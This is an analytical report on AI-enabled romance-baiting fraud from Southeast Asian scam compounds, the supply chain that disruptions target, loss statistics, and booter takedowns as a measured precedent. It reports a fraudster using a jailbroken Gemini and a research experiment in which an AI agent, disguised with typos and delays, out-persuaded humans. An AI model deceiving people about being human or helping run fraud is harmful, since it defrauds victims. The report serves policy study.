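# Does disrupting infrastructure reduce AI-enabled fraud run at industrial scale?

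## How industrial fraud works and how to judge a disruption

Industrial-scale online fraud is a business that uses a large, managed workforce to deceive strangers over the internet. It is concentrated in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. Many operators there run scam compounds, guarded sites where hundreds or thousands of people, often victims of trafficking, defraud others online under managers' control. The industry grew out of casinos and online gambling for Chinese customers. When China closed its borders during the COVID-19 pandemic, operators ran short of staff and gamblers and turned to fraud, according to *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024), a report by a United States Institute of Peace study group of regional specialists. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), puts the workforce at 300,000 people or more, from 66 countries.

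Governments and companies fight this industry by arresting people and by disrupting infrastructure, which means cutting off something a fraud operation needs: electricity, an internet link, web hosting, online accounts, or a way to take or launder payments. Operators now also use generative AI, so AI providers could cut them off too. Measuring whether a disruption reduced victims' losses is much harder than counting what it removed, because the effect on losses depends on what operators can replace and how losses would have changed without the disruption.

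### From first message to laundered money

Romance-baiting is fraud that builds trust over weeks of conversation and then steers the victim to a fake investment platform. Scammers call it pig butchering, a translation of the Chinese *sha zhu pan*. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) explains that the victim is the pig, which the scammer fattens before the slaughter. The scammer offers to share a way of getting rich, whereas an old-fashioned romance scammer asks for help with a hospital bill. The promise of wealth is probably part of why victims hand over entire savings accounts.

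Before a typical case begins, the operator needs workers, a building and power. Recruiters supply the workers, mostly by advertising well-paid jobs that do not exist, and compound operators also buy and sell people among themselves. Police and border officials in the workers' home and transit countries could interrupt that supply, as could the websites that carry the advertisements. Casino owners, local business elites and, in Myanmar, armed groups provide the premises. Survivors told OHCHR about compounds of more than 500 acres with their own supermarkets, restaurants and casinos behind armed guards. One contracted worker, in a post collected for *Characterizing Scam-Driven Human Trafficking Across Chinese Borders and Online Community Responses* (2026), described earning money from the compound and spending all of it there. Normally only the host government or the local armed group can close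 a compound, and both may be profiting from it. The United States Institute of Peace group judged that the main obstacle to enforcement in these countries was political, not technological. Power is a partial exception because it can come from across a border. Thai authorities have disrupted electricity and fuel supplies to compounds just inside Myanmar.

Scam operations also need internet access. Local telecoms companies sell it, carriers in neighbouring countries may supply it across the border, and satellite terminals can bypass both. Smugglers move satellite equipment for these operations through the busy shipping lanes between Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, according to *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026), an article from the investigative outlet OCCRP. Telecoms regulators can order a land line cut, but only the satellite company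 can easily switch off a terminal.

The worker can now send a message that looks like a mistake, such as "J are we still meeting in 5 minutes?", from an account with an attractive profile picture. When the recipient replies that he is not J, the worker apologises and keeps talking. The input at this step is an account on a social network, a dating app or a phone network, which the company that runs the service can close. The worker soon moves the conversation to a private messaging app, whose owner could also act but sees much less. The worker then courts him, sometimes for months and with video calls. This stage takes labour more than anything else, and generative AI matters here because it can write the messages and fake the face on the calls.

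Once the victim trusts the worker, the worker mentions an investment. The victim downloads an app or opens a website that looks like a trading platform. To run it, the operators use software, often from a specialist vendor, along with a domain name from a registrar and space on a hosting company's servers. Some operators buy these tools through guarantee marketplaces, which are Chinese-language escrow markets that run mostly on Telegram. A registrar can suspend the domain name, a host can shut down the server, and an app store can delist the app. A court can order any of them to do so.

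The victim then wires money from a bank to a mainstream cryptocurrency exchange such as Coinbase and buys USDT, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency pegged to a currency, here the dollar) issued by Tether. Up to this point, the money still belongs to the victim, and the bank or exchange can stop the payment. The next transfer, to an address the operators control, is irreversible. The fake platform displays large profits, and the victim deposits more, sometimes with a loan from the scammers. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and then disappear. Other fraudsters may later offer to recover the money for a fee.

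Meanwhile, launderers have been moving the USDT through thousands of digital wallets, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025). Tether can freeze funds at an address, but it has to find the right address before the funds move on. To turn the coins into spendable money, launderers use brokers who trade outside the exchanges, accounts in the names of paid "money mules", and exchanges that make few checks on their customers. One exchange in the Mekong region processed between $49 billion and $64 billion in cryptocurrency from 2021 to 2024, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's article *Cyber-Fraud, Underground Banking, and Technological Innovation Fuels Crime in SE Asia*. Not all of that was necessarily scam money. Banks, regulators and governments with sanctions powers could cut off the cash-out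 stage if the exchange or broker wants to keep its access to the legal financial system.

Much of this chain runs through American companies. In May 2026 the US government's Scam Center Strike Force held what it called Disruption Week, four days of meetings at which investigators gave companies leads on particular targets. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results of U.S. & private industry 'Disruption Week'* (2026) lists participants including SpaceX for satellite internet, Meta, Google, Apple and Microsoft for accounts, Zenlayer for servers and network connections, and Coinbase for cryptocurrency. Foreign governments can reach these digital inputs far more easily than the physical ones supplied by people such as Cambodian landlords and Burmese militias, which partly explains why they pursue the digital ones.

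### Which inputs are chokepoints

The inputs most worth cutting are chokepoints, which many operations need, few suppliers provide, and operators cannot replace quickly or cheaply. Social media accounts meet the first two conditions, because every romance-baiting operation needs them and a handful of companies control most of them, but an operator with a stock of spare accounts hardly notices the loss of one. Workers are also indispensable, but OHCHR relays complaints that centres promptly resume or relocate after raids and replace lost workers with new recruits. Buildings can be replaceable too. Operations run from hotels, gated houses and single apartments as well as giant compounds, and experts told OHCHR that some crews can move within 24 hours.

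USDT is a more promising candidate, since one company issues it and scam operators use it more than any other stablecoin. Finding out whether they could switch to something else, and how difficult that would be, takes an actual disruption and a measurement of recovery time, the time from a disruption until activity returns to its earlier level. A diagram of the supply chain can't show this. The measurement has to track an operator's customers and revenue, not only whether its site is online. After a takedown (the forced removal of a website, server, account or channel by police, a court or the company that hosts it), an operator may have a copy of the site online the same afternoon, but its customers and revenue can take much longer to come back, or may go to a competitor.

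Displacement is the movement of crime to another place, supplier, method or group of victims after a disruption. Observers of Southeast Asia most often describe geographical displacement. The United States Institute of Peace reported that many operators relocated to the Thai border, Cambodia and Laos when Chinese police moved against compounds on Myanmar's northern border in late 2023. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, published by the UN's crime research institute, calls the dominant pattern of early 2026 "displacement rather than disruption".

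Disruption can both displace fraud and reduce it. Moving costs money, and an operator who flees to a remote valley with poor connections, or who has to pay launderers a higher commission, may defraud fewer people for a while or for good. Displacement can also make matters worse if operators end up with better equipment, friendlier protectors or new victims who have never heard of the scam. An evaluation therefore needs to show whether operators moved and compare how much they stole afterwards with how much they would have stolen had they stayed.

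### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Officials who announce a disruption usually describe one of four results, and it is useful to notice which. They may have removed infrastructure, such as accounts, domains or servers. They may have reduced activity, so that fewer scammers are talking to fewer people. They may have reduced the operators' revenue, or they may have reduced victims' losses, which is the purpose of disruption.

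Progress on any one of these may not carry over to the next. Removing accounts does not reduce activity if workers log in to spare ones. Lower activity may barely reduce revenue if managers drop the least promising conversations and keep the victim who is about to remortgage a house. Revenue can also fall without reducing victims' losses. Freezing stolen money deprives the operator of it, but the victim recovers nothing until someone returns it. Higher laundering costs reduce what the operator earns from the same amount of stolen savings. Freezes and higher laundering costs might still protect future victims by making the business less attractive, but that is a further effect that needs its own evidence.

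Disruption Week shows how much the outcomes of a disruption can differ. The strike force reported disruptions across more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, the shutdown of servers and hosting, seven arrests in Thailand, and voluntary freezes of over $3.8 million in cryptocurrency. The account figure is large, but it shows only removal, because the announcement gives no count of the accounts operators had left or replaced. Americans and others reported losing over $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, so $3.8 million equals less than five hours of reported losses. But the announcement came two weeks after the meetings, too early to know the effect on losses.

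In Operation Level Up, by contrast, FBI agents identify people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment fraud and tell them so, without cutting off any infrastructure. In 2025 the agents notified 3,780 victims, 78 percent of whom had not realised they were being defrauded. The FBI estimated the savings at about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 a person. That estimate depends on a guess about how much more each victim would have sent, and the FBI has an interest in a generous guess, but it does measure the right quantity, which is the losses prevented.

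### What the loss figures measure

Three figures come up constantly in discussions of this industry, and they measure different things.

The FBI's figures come from complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3. Reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud were $3.96 billion in 2023, $5.8 billion in 2024 and over $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI attributes these scams largely, though not entirely, to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia. It assigns each complaint only one crime type, so the investment total excludes romance-baiting complaints classed as "confidence/romance". Reported losses in that category were $929 million in 2025, of which about $395 million involved cryptocurrency. Many victims also never complain. The Consumer Federation of America, as reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026), estimated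 that all online scams and crimes cost over seven times what people reported to the FBI.

The share of victims who complain to the FBI may well change over time, in which case under-reporting distorts the trend in the FBI's figures as well as their level. Complaints about all types of investment fraud rose 52 percent between 2024 and 2025, from 47,919 to 72,984, but the losses reported in them rose only 32 percent, so the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. These totals could mean that scammers caught more people and took less from each, or that more people with smaller losses started to report them.

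The second figure comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which estimated losses from scams across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, as Koroleva reported. It covers all scams, not only those involving cryptocurrency investments. The agency's previous range, for 2023, was $18 billion to $37 billion (UNODC, 2024). Losses may have at least doubled since then, but the earlier range covered only East and Southeast Asia, so some of the increase comes from adding Australia and New Zealand.

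The UN human rights office (OHCHR)'s figure is the most quoted and the weakest. OHCHR wrote that "some sources" put the industry's annual global profits at some $64 billion, while UN News (2026), reporting on the same document, called the $64 billion revenues. OHCHR's footnote leads to *Compound crime* (2025), by GI-TOC, a research group on organised crime. The number matches one that the United States Institute of Peace had published a year earlier, when it multiplied 500,000 scammers by $350 a day and 365 days to get $63.9 billion.

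Both inputs are estimates, not measurements of money. The study group started from Chinese estimates that over a million people had worked in Southeast Asian online gambling before the pandemic, assumed that at least half had switched to scamming, and allowed for some 70,000 later arrivals from China and thousands from elsewhere. The $350 came from a UNODC estimate for Cambodia, which the group applied unchanged to Myanmar, Dubai and everywhere else. Its members thought the result was conservative, and some felt strongly that the true figure was much higher. But the total depends heavily on the headcount. With OHCHR's minimum of 300,000 workers, the same formula gives $38 billion. The figure also wouldn't reflect a disruption unless someone recounted the workers or revised the $350, so it would stay at $63.9 billion even if every compound lost half its income.

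Adding the three figures together would count some of the same money two or three times. Suppose an Australian lost her savings to a Cambodian compound in 2025. Her loss falls within UNODC's range. If she also complained to IC3, which accepts reports from abroad, it is in the FBI's total too, and the worker who deceived her is one of the notional half million in OHCHR's estimate, each bringing in $350 a day. The figures can't be compared directly either. UNODC's estimate for one region is larger than OHCHR's for the whole world, but the two cover different years and different sets of crimes, and UNODC counts what victims lost while OHCHR counts what scammers supposedly brought in.

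### Why rising losses do not prove failure

The FBI's figure for losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by more than 80 percent between 2023 and 2025, while governments raided compounds, imposed sanctions and pressed companies to remove accounts. These measures may have failed, but the increase does not prove it, because the figures do not show how much would have been lost without them. If losses would otherwise have tripled, the measures reduced them substantially.

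Reported losses also lag behind thefts. Romance-baiting takes weeks or months, and most of the people Operation Level Up reached did not yet know they were victims. A complaint filed in December may describe money that left the bank in spring, so a disruption in October could cut thefts sharply but barely change that year's total. Losses can also fall regardless of what the police do, because people have grown warier or scammers have moved on to another country.

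One remedy is an interrupted time series. The analyst collects many measurements at regular intervals before the disruption, projects their trend forward, and checks whether the actual figures depart from the projection when the disruption happens, and for how long. This method needs a clear date for the disruption, frequent data, and no other big change at the same time. Three annual totals are far too few. Weekly payments into known scam addresses would be much better, as would monthly losses sorted by date of payment instead of date of complaint.

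The other remedy is to compare against a country, market or group of compounds that the disruption did not affect but that was otherwise following a similar trend. The outcome there serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the disruption.

In an invented example, scammers in the same compounds target two countries. In January, Country A forces hosting companies and platforms to block fake trading sites, and Country B does nothing.

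| | Monthly losses before | Monthly losses after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (blocks sites) | $100 million | $120 million | +20% |
| Country B (does nothing) | $80 million | $120 million | +50% |

If Country A would otherwise have followed Country B's path, it would have lost $150 million a month, so the blocking saved $30 million a month. Country A's newspapers will probably still call the policy a failure because losses went up.

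That conclusion assumes that the disruption did not affect B's losses, which is false if it displaced scammers from A to B. Suppose that scammers who found A harder to reach took an extra $10 million a month from B. Without that displacement, B's losses would have risen by 37.5 percent, to $110 million. At the same rate, A's losses would have reached $137.5 million without the disruption, so the disruption saved A $17.5 million a month. After subtracting the extra $10 million lost in B, the net saving across both countries is $7.5 million a month, a quarter of the first estimate. If the scammers get around the blocks after three months, the policy saves $22.5 million in total, while the two countries still lose a combined $240 million in each of those months.

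## What generative AI changes inside a scam operation

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, may make some of a fraud operation's inputs much easier to replace, and so less worth disrupting. Interviews, leaked files and the scam industry's own software show that scam workers use it every day. The evidence is much weaker on whether AI increases what operators steal or could let them do without workers altogether.

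### One worker's month

Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he posed online as Ella, a 28-year-old from Singapore. He had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles while supervisors patrolled the desks with electric batons. The Associated Press' *How global scammers use US tech to fleece people* (2026), the main story of a joint investigation with the PBS documentary series FRONTLINE, opens with records of his work that he smuggled out. According to the records, he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, including a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina.

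Fifty thousand people in a month is nearly 1,700 a day, or one every 30 seconds through a 14-hour shift. At that rate, most can only have received an opening message or a few lines after it, so the figure measures how many people one worker could contact, not how many relationships he kept going or how many people paid. Still, his native language is Malayalam, and it is hard to see how he could have held even the short conversations without machine translation.

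Koorimannil worked on a platform called KT at the Tai Chang compound, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), which summarizes the same reporting. KT supported his conversations and tracked his performance. He said he was beaten for poor results and that he eventually paid 500,000 rupees, about $5,300, for his release.

He is only one source, but the reporters also had tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photos, and interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers. They concluded that developers had built specialist scam software on American AI models, mainly OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. They found no evidence that the American companies had broken the law.

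The reporters also analysed 202,013 internet connections from devices at four compounds in Myanmar and found that American-registered companies had carried one in five. They used commercial advertising data, which covers only devices that reveal their location. The Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* explains that such data cannot show what the users were doing with the connection.

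### What workers use AI for

Most of the detail on particular tasks comes from two studies. The first, *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), is by an analyst at C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats. C4ADS worked with the Associated Press to take apart KT and a rival suite called 007TG, which scammers in the Philippines had used. Both vendors advertised their software as a tool for Chinese businesses expanding abroad, sold it through Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency.

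The second study, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held more senior or specialised jobs, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. In late 2024 the researchers added detailed questions about AI and put them to 34 people, all of whom reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the sample can't show what share of all operations use AI, but a practice that all 34 describe is unlikely to be rare.

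Translation is the best-documented use. KT translates over 100 languages through four services, including ChatGPT. Managers can also have any chat log translated into Chinese, so they can supervise conversations they could not otherwise read. A 2024 job advertisement for an engineer to build part of 007TG included requirements for translating voice messages and text inside images, and for translating messages back into the original language, presumably to catch mistakes. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that translated messages between Urdu and English for another kind of fraud, in which victims pay fees to unlock wages from a fake job.

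Workers also have AI write for them. Gressel and colleagues found that workers routinely paste in the victim's latest messages, or the whole conversation, and ask for a reply. They also paste in rough drafts and ask for them in the style of, say, an "upper-class professional". This needs no special software. In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025), a Kenyan survivor named Okindo said that many of the hundreds of forced labourers in his room used the free version of ChatGPT to write to Americans. Reuters could not verify his whole account, though an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he had been freed from a compound. KT adds a role-play chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that stores what a worker enters about a profession and suggests replies that suit the part, so a worker who left school at 14 might pass for an engineer.

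The evidence on running many conversations at once is more mixed. One 007TG product, SCRM Champion, puts 15 messaging and social platforms on a single screen, drafts automatic replies and suggests follow-ups. It also lets workers hand victims to one another, and its makers wanted it to show whether a colleague had already contacted the same person. But most of these are ordinary office software features. When Gressel and colleagues asked about workers using a language model to answer several victims at once, they heard only of small trials. They put such automation in a category that fewer than 35 percent of the 34 interviewees described. Koorimannil's hundred conversations per shift may have been unusual.

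Face-swapping is common by the same measure. Of the 34, at least three-quarters described synthetic media, typically a short video call in which software replaces the worker's face with the persona's to end the victim's doubts. Vendors sell face-swap tools on guarantee marketplaces. Some crews instead have someone who resembles the persona take the call.

There is less evidence on cloned voices. The interview study puts face and voice in a single category, and its example is the face-swapped call, so the high figure doesn't show that voice cloning is routine.

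It isn't clear that AI can save scam operations much money on fake websites. A Chinese trafficking survivor who had been held in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, told the researchers that a replica trading site cost a little over $200 on Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, including the source code. The clearest example of AI setting up a fraudster's infrastructure comes from outside the compounds. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking man who worked alone and ran a political Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers. From September 2025, he used a jailbroken version of Gemini to write posts, set up infrastructure and run a chatbot for a cryptocurrency fraud aimed at Americans.

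Managers use software to monitor the workers. CloudSeven, another 007TG product, takes random screenshots of workers' desktops and uses AI to write reports on their behaviour. SCRM Champion advertises a feature that analyses how the emotions in a target's replies change, which a manager could use to see whether the worker is making progress.

The software study found model names in programs' code, which shows that a program can call a model but not that any scammer has used it. CloudSeven's code lists over 20 American, French and Chinese AI models and providers, but Di Girolamo could not determine which, if any, the desktop-monitoring component uses. Insiders told the interviewers that they had strict orders to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, so some of the listed models may have had few users in the compounds.

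### How much of the work is conversation

Gressel and colleagues divide romance-baiting into three stages: Hook (making contact and filtering out poor prospects), Line (building trust) and Sinker (extracting the money). They worked out who did what in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using survivors' accounts and floor plan sketches, and staffing data that human resources staff confirmed. Hook and Line employed 87 percent of the staff, or about 260 people. The remaining 40 or so handled extraction, laundering, technology and management.

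The researchers describe the 87 percent as doing work that is "readily susceptible to automation", but the figure comes from a single division, and another might have far more recruiters, guards or programmers. The split between junior and senior work is better supported. Insiders across the interviews said that low-level workers handle the early conversation and that senior specialists take over once the victim trusts the persona. The early work is mostly text, and much of it follows a script.

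Yet none of the insiders described an operation that had fully automated trust-building, let alone the whole scam. The main reason they gave was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying AI companies for each message a model reads and writes. That judgement was based on prices in 2024 and 2025, and could change if models get cheaper or workers get harder to hold.

### The week-long trust experiment

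The same researchers also tested whether AI could build trust. They told 22 volunteers that they would spend a week getting to know two people over WhatsApp, but one of the two was an AI agent. The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o mainly for summaries and management. Both the human and the agent followed a seven-day plan that drew on real scam playbooks, kept the conversation platonic and used only text.

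Instant, flawless paragraphs would have revealed that a language model was writing, so the researchers added a layer that broke replies into short bursts, inserted small typos and waited a few minutes before answering. The agent summarised each day's chat to refer back to later, checked in after long silences and went offline at night. Some participants briefly suspected that it wasn't human, usually because it seemed to know so much.

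On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of the 22 participants, or about ten people, and the human persuaded 18 percent, or about four. Participants also rated the AI higher on an overall trust score. If people trusted the two partners equally, a difference at least that large would occur less than one time in a hundred (p = 0.007).

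The trust result is more robust than the compliance result. Ten participants obeyed the AI and four obeyed the human, but each participant dealt with both, so the statistical comparison depends on how many obeyed only one. On McNemar's exact test, a standard two-sided test for such paired answers, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level only if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. The requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, so some people may have preferred the productivity app.

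The human partners came from the first author's university, had six hours of training and took part as one of their work duties. Real scammers have months of practice, and many of them face a beating if they fail. The researchers acknowledge that their human partners probably did worse than a real syndicate's staff would. But a compound worker with a hundred conversations open can't give each person much attention, and attention seems to have been the AI's main advantage. One participant called it "a very good listener", and participants sent it 70 to 80 percent of all their messages.

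The volunteers were mostly graduates who had agreed to talk to both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas most people who receive a stranger's text ignore it. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out. Nobody had to hand over money, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than giving away a pension. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a language model available in early 2025 could keep up a convincing friendship for a week, at least as well as a briefly trained amateur. That covers much of the work the 87 percent do, but not making the first approach or taking the money at the end.

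### Do operations that buy AI steal more?

Scam operations with payments to AI vendors visible on the blockchain took $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 taken by those without such payments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. Chainalysis, the cryptocurrency-tracing company that produced the figures, reads the gap as a sign that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and persuade them better.

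AI might raise a scam operation's income. But larger operations would also be more likely to buy AI, and that alone could produce the gap in income between operations that buy it and those that don't. In a hypothetical case where AI has no effect on income, 100 large operations take $5 million each and 900 small ones take $500,000 each. If 60 of the large operations and 45 of the small ones pay an AI vendor, those 105 average about $3.1 million each, while the rest average about $700,000.

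| Invented example | Operations | Combined revenue | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an AI vendor (60 large, 45 small) | 105 | $322.5 million | $3.07 million |
| Do not pay one (40 large, 855 small) | 895 | $627.5 million | $0.70 million |

The buyers take more than four times as much as the others, although AI gave them no benefit. Real operations surely vary in size more than these do.

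The comparison is also weak because operations with no visible payment to an AI vendor may still use AI. The workers in Okindo's room used a free version of ChatGPT, and neither free use nor a credit card subscription leaves a trace on a blockchain. If nearly every operation uses a chatbot, as the interviews suggest, Chainalysis is comparing operations that pay specialist vendors in cryptocurrency with all the others. Investigators also tend to know more of a large operation's wallets, so they are more likely to spot its payments to a vendor.

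The totals are also inconclusive. Chainalysis traced at least $14 billion to cryptocurrency scammers in 2025, compared with $13 billion in 2024, and expects the 2025 figure to reach $17 billion as it identifies more of their wallets. That would be a rise of about 30 percent. If AI multiplied a typical operation's income by 4.5 and was spreading quickly through the industry, the total would probably have risen more, although enforcement and other changes also affected it. The average scam payment rose by 253 percent to $2,764. If that average covers the same payments as the totals, the number of payments must have fallen by more than 60 percent, which fits poorly with the idea that AI mainly helps scammers reach more people.

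A better test would follow the same operations before and after their first payment to an AI vendor, and compare them with operations of similar size that had not yet paid one. Without that comparison, the $3.2 million figure is good evidence that successful scammers buy AI, but only weak evidence that AI caused their success. Similarly, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* reports that at least four scam networks with links to 007TG received $75 million, but nobody knows how much of that they owed to the software.

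### Which inputs AI could replace

Of all the inputs to a scam operation, AI seems most likely to reduce the need for workers, and if operators needed fewer workers, they would need fewer compounds. So far, researchers have observed that AI changes what each worker can do. For example, a recruit who speaks only Malayalam can use it to write to someone in Argentina. The claim that operators therefore employ fewer people is an inference, and most current evidence is against it.

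Operators are still building and hiring. The Associated Press verified satellite images of 25 scam compounds in Myanmar that had appeared or grown significantly since a crackdown in October 2025. A sample of device data from spring 2026 showed that at least 13 of them were using Starlink, the satellite internet service. In July 2026, McPherson wrote for Reuters that, according to UNODC, recruiters were advertising for people who speak German, Polish, Dutch and several other European languages. These advertisements suggest that translation software has not made language skills worthless. Perhaps operators want fluent speakers for calls, or for the victims with the most money. OpenAI found one scam network using AI to make pictures for its job advertisements.

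If AI let each of the 260 conversational workers in the 300-person Myanmar division handle twice as many victims, the managers could let 130 of them go. They could also keep everyone and talk to twice as many people, which is more tempting when workers are cheap and can't leave. Extra workers would remain profitable until the managers eventually ran short of promising targets or of senior specialists to finish the job.

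Many observers expect operators to automate anyway. Gressel and colleagues write of the "inevitability of full automation", partly because raids make a large captive workforce a liability. UNODC expects criminal groups to adopt AI agents that find and manipulate victims with less human direction. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, another company that traces cryptocurrency, told the Associated Press in *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) that "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore." These are forecasts, though reasonable ones. The Russian-speaking fraudster with the Telegram channel shows that one person can already do several jobs that a compound splits between departments, but he was not building relationships with thousands of victims.

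If the forecasts are right, pressure on compounds could itself push operators to replace workers with AI, displacing the fraud to another method. An operation run by software on rented servers in another country would have no dormitory for police to raid, and cutting the power to a valley in Myanmar wouldn't stop it. It would, however, depend more heavily on hosting, online accounts and access to AI models. It would also involve fewer trafficked people, which would be a gain even if fraud victims lost as much as before.

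AI probably also makes some inputs cheaper to rebuild after a takedown. Managers already circulate libraries of successful prompts, and some crews use a language model to write many variations on the wrong-number message. A crew that loses its personas and scripts can generate new ones in an afternoon. After a raid, replacement workers may need less training if the software supplies the language and the patter. However, no measured recovery times support any of this, and some of the resilience has little to do with AI. One 007TG product advertised the permanent transfer of data from banned accounts, which would presumably let a worker who lost a WhatsApp account keep the victim's history. Fake websites were cheap before AI. Interviewees put the price of an identity for setting up a new profile at $70 to $100, and AI does not obviously lower it.

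Moving money is the part of the business that AI has changed least. Operators still need a bank to release the victim's savings and someone to cash out the cryptocurrency. Insiders said syndicates left extraction and laundering to trusted senior staff because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. UNODC expects AI agents to help with laundering eventually. The agents might move funds faster and leave less time for a freeze, but they would still be moving USDT that Tether can block, through exchanges and brokers that governments can sanction. If AI brings in more victims, more money will have to pass through the same few companies.

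## The best-measured precedent: takedowns of attack-for-hire websites and spam payments

Researchers have rarely measured scam takedowns well enough to separate their effects from other changes at the time. They have measured takedowns of booters much better. Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month of ten-minute attacks costs about $20, according to *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers. Ten minutes is enough to knock a gaming opponent off a home connection, or a school offline before a maths test.

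Booters, like scam operations, depend on domains, hosting and payment companies, but they are much easier to study. Researchers can count traces of their attacks every week, while stolen savings show up in complaints months later, if at all. The two businesses also differ in ways that affect how they respond to takedowns. Booter customers go looking for the service, many of them are teenagers, and most of the sites earn very little. A booter that loses its web address also loses the customers who can't find the new one, whereas a romance-baiting worker can send the victim another link.

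### Two waves of seizures

On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Police also arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. On 5 May 2023 a second wave of seizures took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) follows both waves. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the targets, and they hosted the warning page shown at the seized addresses, so they could log who was still trying to reach the sites.

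Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most kept nearly the same name but changed the ending, such as from .com to .net. The other 23 never reappeared, and two of their operators turned to selling their code or looking for freelance work. After the second wave, all 11 came back, and their sites took a median of 42 hours to recover. The median time from registering a new domain to having a working site fell from eight hours to two. Operators had also begun to make their domains harder to take down by registering fewer of them with American companies, whose share fell from 88 percent in the first wave to 69 percent in the second.

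By that measure the seizures had little effect, but the returned sites got 80 to 90 percent less traffic than the old ones. Many customers presumably never found the new address or no longer trusted it. British police had set up fake booters to encourage that distrust, though these drew only about 7,000 visits in two months. A well-known booter may recover better than most. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that one booter seized in an earlier FBI operation, in December 2018, had a new domain among the million most popular websites within three days.

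Individual sites lost traffic, but the market did not shrink for long. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported carrying out, were still running after both waves, and new small ones opened. About a quarter of the internet addresses that reached the warning pages had tried more than one seized site, so many customers already knew of another booter.

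### How far attacks fell

Vu and colleagues counted attacks in four ways. Many booter attacks exploit misconfigured servers. The attacker sends them small requests with a forged return address, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Two of the counts came from Hopscotch and AmpPot, research networks of decoys that imitate these servers and log the requests. The third came from Netscout, a company that sells protection against attacks and supplied alerts from its customers' networks. The fourth came from the booters themselves, about three-quarters of which advertise running totals on their sites. The researchers visited 207 booters every Monday for two years to record these totals. Operators could inflate them, but a sudden jump would be obvious in the weekly records.

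The researchers analysed the counts as an interrupted time series, using negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than chance would explain. The logarithm of the expected number of attacks each week is the sum of a long-run trend, an adjustment for the month, and a term, *c*, that applies only in the weeks after a takedown. The takedown therefore multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^*c*. For Hopscotch, *c* was −0.499 after the first wave, and e^−0.499 is about 0.61, a fall of 39 percent. The table converts the other published coefficients in the same way.

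| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before and after first wave | Effect of first wave (December 2022) | Christmas 2021, no takedown | Effect of second wave (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 → 25,000 | −39% † | −37% † | +27% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 → 40,000 | −43% † | +24% | −33% |
| Netscout, booter-style attacks | 100,000 → 70,000 | −16% † | −18% † | +3% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million → 45 million | −13% † | −9% | 0% |

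† Statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The sources cover different parts of the traffic, so only the changes are comparable.

Vu and colleagues report that the first wave of takedowns cut attacks by 20 to 40 percent for at most about six weeks. Their regressions give a slightly wider range, from 13 to 43 percent. The Christmas column raises some doubt about whether the takedowns caused the fall. In two of the four counts, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when nobody had seized anything, as they did a year later. The data cover only two Christmases, so it is hard to know how much attacks normally fall then. The researchers also tried different start and end dates for the takedowns' effect and kept those that fitted best, which tends to exaggerate the effect. They call their estimate an upper bound.

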